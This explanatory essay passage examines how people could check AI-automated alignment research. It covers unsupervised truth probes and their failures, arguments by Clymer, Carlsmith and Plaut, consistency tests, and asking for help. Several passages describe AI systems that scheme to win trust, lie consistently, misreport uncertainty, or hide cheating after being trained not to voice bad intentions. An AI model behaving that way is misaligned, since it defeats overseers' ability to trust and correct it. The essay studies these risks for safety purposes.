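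A company that asked an agent to pick out the few most important papers would depend on the agent's judgment of importance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of the larger body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these studies alone, so people could read everything that the estimate relies on. Accurate predictions would show that the new studies summarized the research faithfully, but the original conclusions could still be false.

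### Looking for the truth inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by finding what the model itself represents as true. If a network has an internal signal for whether a statement is true, they might be able to find that signal without using any correct answers. This approach is called unsupervised elicitation.

One method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. Researchers add "True" to a claim and record the network's representation, then do the same with "False". They train a probe, a very simple model, to turn each representation into a probability. If these are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

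$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that detects truth makes both terms small, but so does a probe for any other property that flips with the answer, such as whether a professor mentioned in the question would agree.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how often such methods find the wrong property. The methods tested included prompting a model with its own earlier answers as examples, and training a probe with labels on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger. The researchers used 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They scored the methods against the correct answers, which they had for most of the questions.

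In one test, each school mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the method had to pick the right one. The researchers added a line giving a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers added punctuation to one solution instead, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer lowered accuracy more because it stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense.

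The researchers also tested the methods on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with a prompt that explicitly asked which were factually correct. Every type of method except the one that combined many probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Another test resembles the search for scheming, where nearly all the available examples may be harmless. Methods had to detect sequences of computer commands that downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50%. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 75%. It reached 87% with the larger Llama model but 67% with the smaller one. That training on such a simple task could carry over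 to detecting malicious commands is encouraging, but without the answers nobody would have known which model it worked for.

### Confidence where there is no answer

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no factual answer. An ideal method would give right solutions a very high truth score, wrong ones a very low score, and political claims something in between. If G is the set of scores on mathematics and P the set of scores on politics, the researchers measured relative confidence as

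$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, and μ is the average. The result is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods ranked a right solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average scores are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. A user who trusted only the extreme scores would therefore accept many answers to questions that have no correct answer.

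A low figure can have another cause. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains that some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which pushes the two averages apart. Others treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions, and one classified all the liberal answers as correct.

The model contained the necessary information, because a probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim did well on the mixed set. The other methods failed to find this information without labels. Averaging many probes, or combining unsupervised training with easy labelled examples, helped only sometimes.

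The tests favored unsupervised probes in one way. Such a probe may separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which, so the researchers chose whichever labeling scored better, which requires known answers. On the other hand, they did not let the models reason before answering, did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Mixing school mathematics with politics is also artificial. The results show that good scores on standard test questions are weak evidence that a method will work on a question nobody can check, though they do not show that every such method will fail. As Canavan and colleagues point out, a failure on a real task that nobody can check could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

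### Training the researcher instead of the answer

Joshua Clymer, who led the 2023 experiments on reward models, makes a more hopeful argument in his 2025 essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. He answers the common objection that people who don't know how to make powerful AI safe will train their agents on their own confusions and end up with agents that have the same confusions.

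Clymer replies that the training need not supply the answers if it can produce agents that improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do and report their findings accurately. Such agents might start with people's mistaken opinions but correct them through research. A company could train this skill on questions that do get answers, such as what an experiment will show when somebody runs it.

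The argument assumes that skill at finding the truth carries over to questions without feedback. It also assumes that the agents will report what they find, even though training on checkable questions can equally reward Christiano's other policy, giving the answers that people expect. Bowkis and colleagues also object that physicists believed in the ether for decades and abandoned it only after experiments and a better theory forced them to, while we may not get a similar chance to correct a safety estimate.

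But the nature of the work gives Clymer's position some support. Much safety research consists of experiments on models too weak to do great harm, and agents can be wrong about these models many times before anyone decides whether to release a new one. The difficult step is the last one, applying the results from the weaker models to the new model.

### Judging the process

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about its authors' reputation and peer review. The two often depend on each other. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

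When people can no longer judge an AI system's output, they have to rely more on what they know about the system. Carlsmith suggests that this knowledge could come from a science of how AI systems generalize and from tools for seeing what happens inside them.

For the first, suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, but only the step to level 3 goes beyond the answers people know. Christiano's two policies would both pass at levels 1 and 2 and might differ only at level 3.

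Researchers can partly fix this by using supervisors who know less. If a student can check only level 1 and an expert can check level 2, the student trains the system and the expert grades it on level 2. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks like this that are hard for a non-expert to supervise but easy for an expert. Doing well on level 2 would be evidence that the system does more than imitate its supervisor, though it could still be imitating experts, whose opinions are in its training data.

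For the second source, very good tools might show that a system is trying its hardest to answer correctly, even if nobody can judge the answer. That would be valuable, but the system could still be wrong. The models that designed proteins were presumably trying, and most of their designs did not bind. The probes that Canavan and colleagues tested are simple tools of this kind, and they often detected something other than truth.

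Carlsmith distinguishes using such a tool to check a system from training the system to pass that check. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model stopped expressing them but continued to cheat.

He is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can check, because people have a fairly good record of judging work in physics and biology. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, where they can only think and argue. He proposes automating the checkable safety research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. The safety estimate is itself partly hard to check, because someone has to combine many different results into one judgment of risk.

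A footnote in *Can we safely automate alignment research* quotes a pessimistic view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He says that people spent ten years unable to work out whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest, and that they would do worse with an AI system that might be lying. He makes an exception for research into the internals of networks, where he thinks people can see whether the results are good. He and Carlsmith agree that some safety research is checkable, but they disagree about how much that research would achieve.

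Carlsmith acknowledges that scheming is the most serious difficulty for his approach. A scheming system could deliberately do well at levels 1 and 2 to win trust. Its behaviour therefore supports a safety estimate only if there is some other reason to think it isn't scheming, which is what the estimate was supposed to establish. Examining its internals might provide that reason, unless the system can manipulate them too. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

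### Tests that remain possible

A supervisor who can't check an AI system's final answer can still test the system on research finished after its training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and asking an agent to continue the project from the middle. Carlsmith also suggests testing supervisors, by having physicists who don't know string theory use an AI system to reproduce recent string theory results that the system has never seen.

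These tests rule out memorised answers if no later information has leaked into the training data. They measure performance only on questions that people have answered. Even a perfect score on 60 of them is consistent with an error rate of about 5% on similar questions, and the rate could be much higher on questions that nobody has answered. Older models can be tested on more questions, because more research has appeared since their training ended, but they are less like the system in question.

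A supervisor can detect some errors without knowing any correct answers, by looking for contradictions. Suppose a system answers many yes-or-no questions, each asked in two equivalent wordings, and its answers conflict for 20% of the questions. One answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. A similar test works for probabilities. If a system gives a 5% chance that the new model is scheming and, when asked separately, an 87% chance that it isn't, the two figures add up to 92% instead of 100%. Any consistent pair of probabilities must therefore differ from at least one of these figures by 4 points or more.

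Such a test can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because a system that always agreed with the professor, or lied carefully, would never contradict itself.

The supervisor can also check parts of an argument. A proof checker can verify any formal steps, and researchers can rerun experiments. Other parts require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new system. Splitting the argument still helps if people judge these parts better than they judge the whole.

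Putting the parts back together is harder. Suppose the conclusion requires ten steps to all be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right after checking. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. It could be as high as 95% if errors tend to occur together, and it is 50% if they never coincide. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up problems, such as debates between AI systems, don't deal with this adequately.

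One team can test how well reviewers find errors by planting some in a collection of papers for them to check. If the reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, a simple estimate is that they catch 90% of errors and have missed one real error. This assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Training for human approval tends to leave the errors that people find hardest to see, so the reviewers may have missed more than one.

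### Asking for help

The system might also detect when a situation is unfamiliar, and then ask a person for help or do something safe, such as nothing. Plaut proposes this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), using the example of a robot trained to make coffee on an empty counter. One day there is a vase on the counter, and nothing in the robot's training settles whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training data would fix this case, but no training can cover every situation.

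He and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a better player and compared ways of deciding when it should do so.

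Two simple rules worked best: asking for help when the agent's preferred move had a low probability, and asking at random with a fixed chance at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask, perhaps because moving a small coin barely changes the picture. Asking at random at every step worked because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing, which gave it more chances to ask. If reaching the wall had been dangerous, help would often have come too late.

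Language models provide somewhat better warning signs. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct. Chat models' probabilities were not accurate in themselves. For example, a model might always give 90% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The 80% would be far too high, but a user could still tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The signal was stronger in more capable models. But all these questions had correct answers, and the political claims in Canavan and colleagues' test show that a score can indicate just as much confidence when there is no correct answer.

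A simple instruction can also make models more cautious. In another experiment, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers, and a language model scored their performance from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in specified risky situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

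This is a large gain in safety for a very small loss of helpfulness. But the researchers did not compare the option to quit with a prompt that only told the agents to be careful, so the option may not explain the gain.

Plaut and his collaborators also proved that an agent can learn to act almost as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is and that knowledge carries over between similar situations. A second theorem covers an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. It assumes that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 5 points in a fully familiar situation and loses at most 1 point per unit of unfamiliarity, then acting is safe up to 5 units.

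No mentor knows the answer for the safety estimate, so the company is in the second agent's position and can abstain by not releasing the system. But the theorem's assumption may fail, because a slightly more capable system could become able to evade human control, and the possible harm would then jump instead of growing gradually. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of training a system to be safe, not as a way to catch one that isn't. He also expects commercial pressure to release agents that people can't adequately supervise, and a company that waits whenever its system is uncertain may lose business to one that doesn't.
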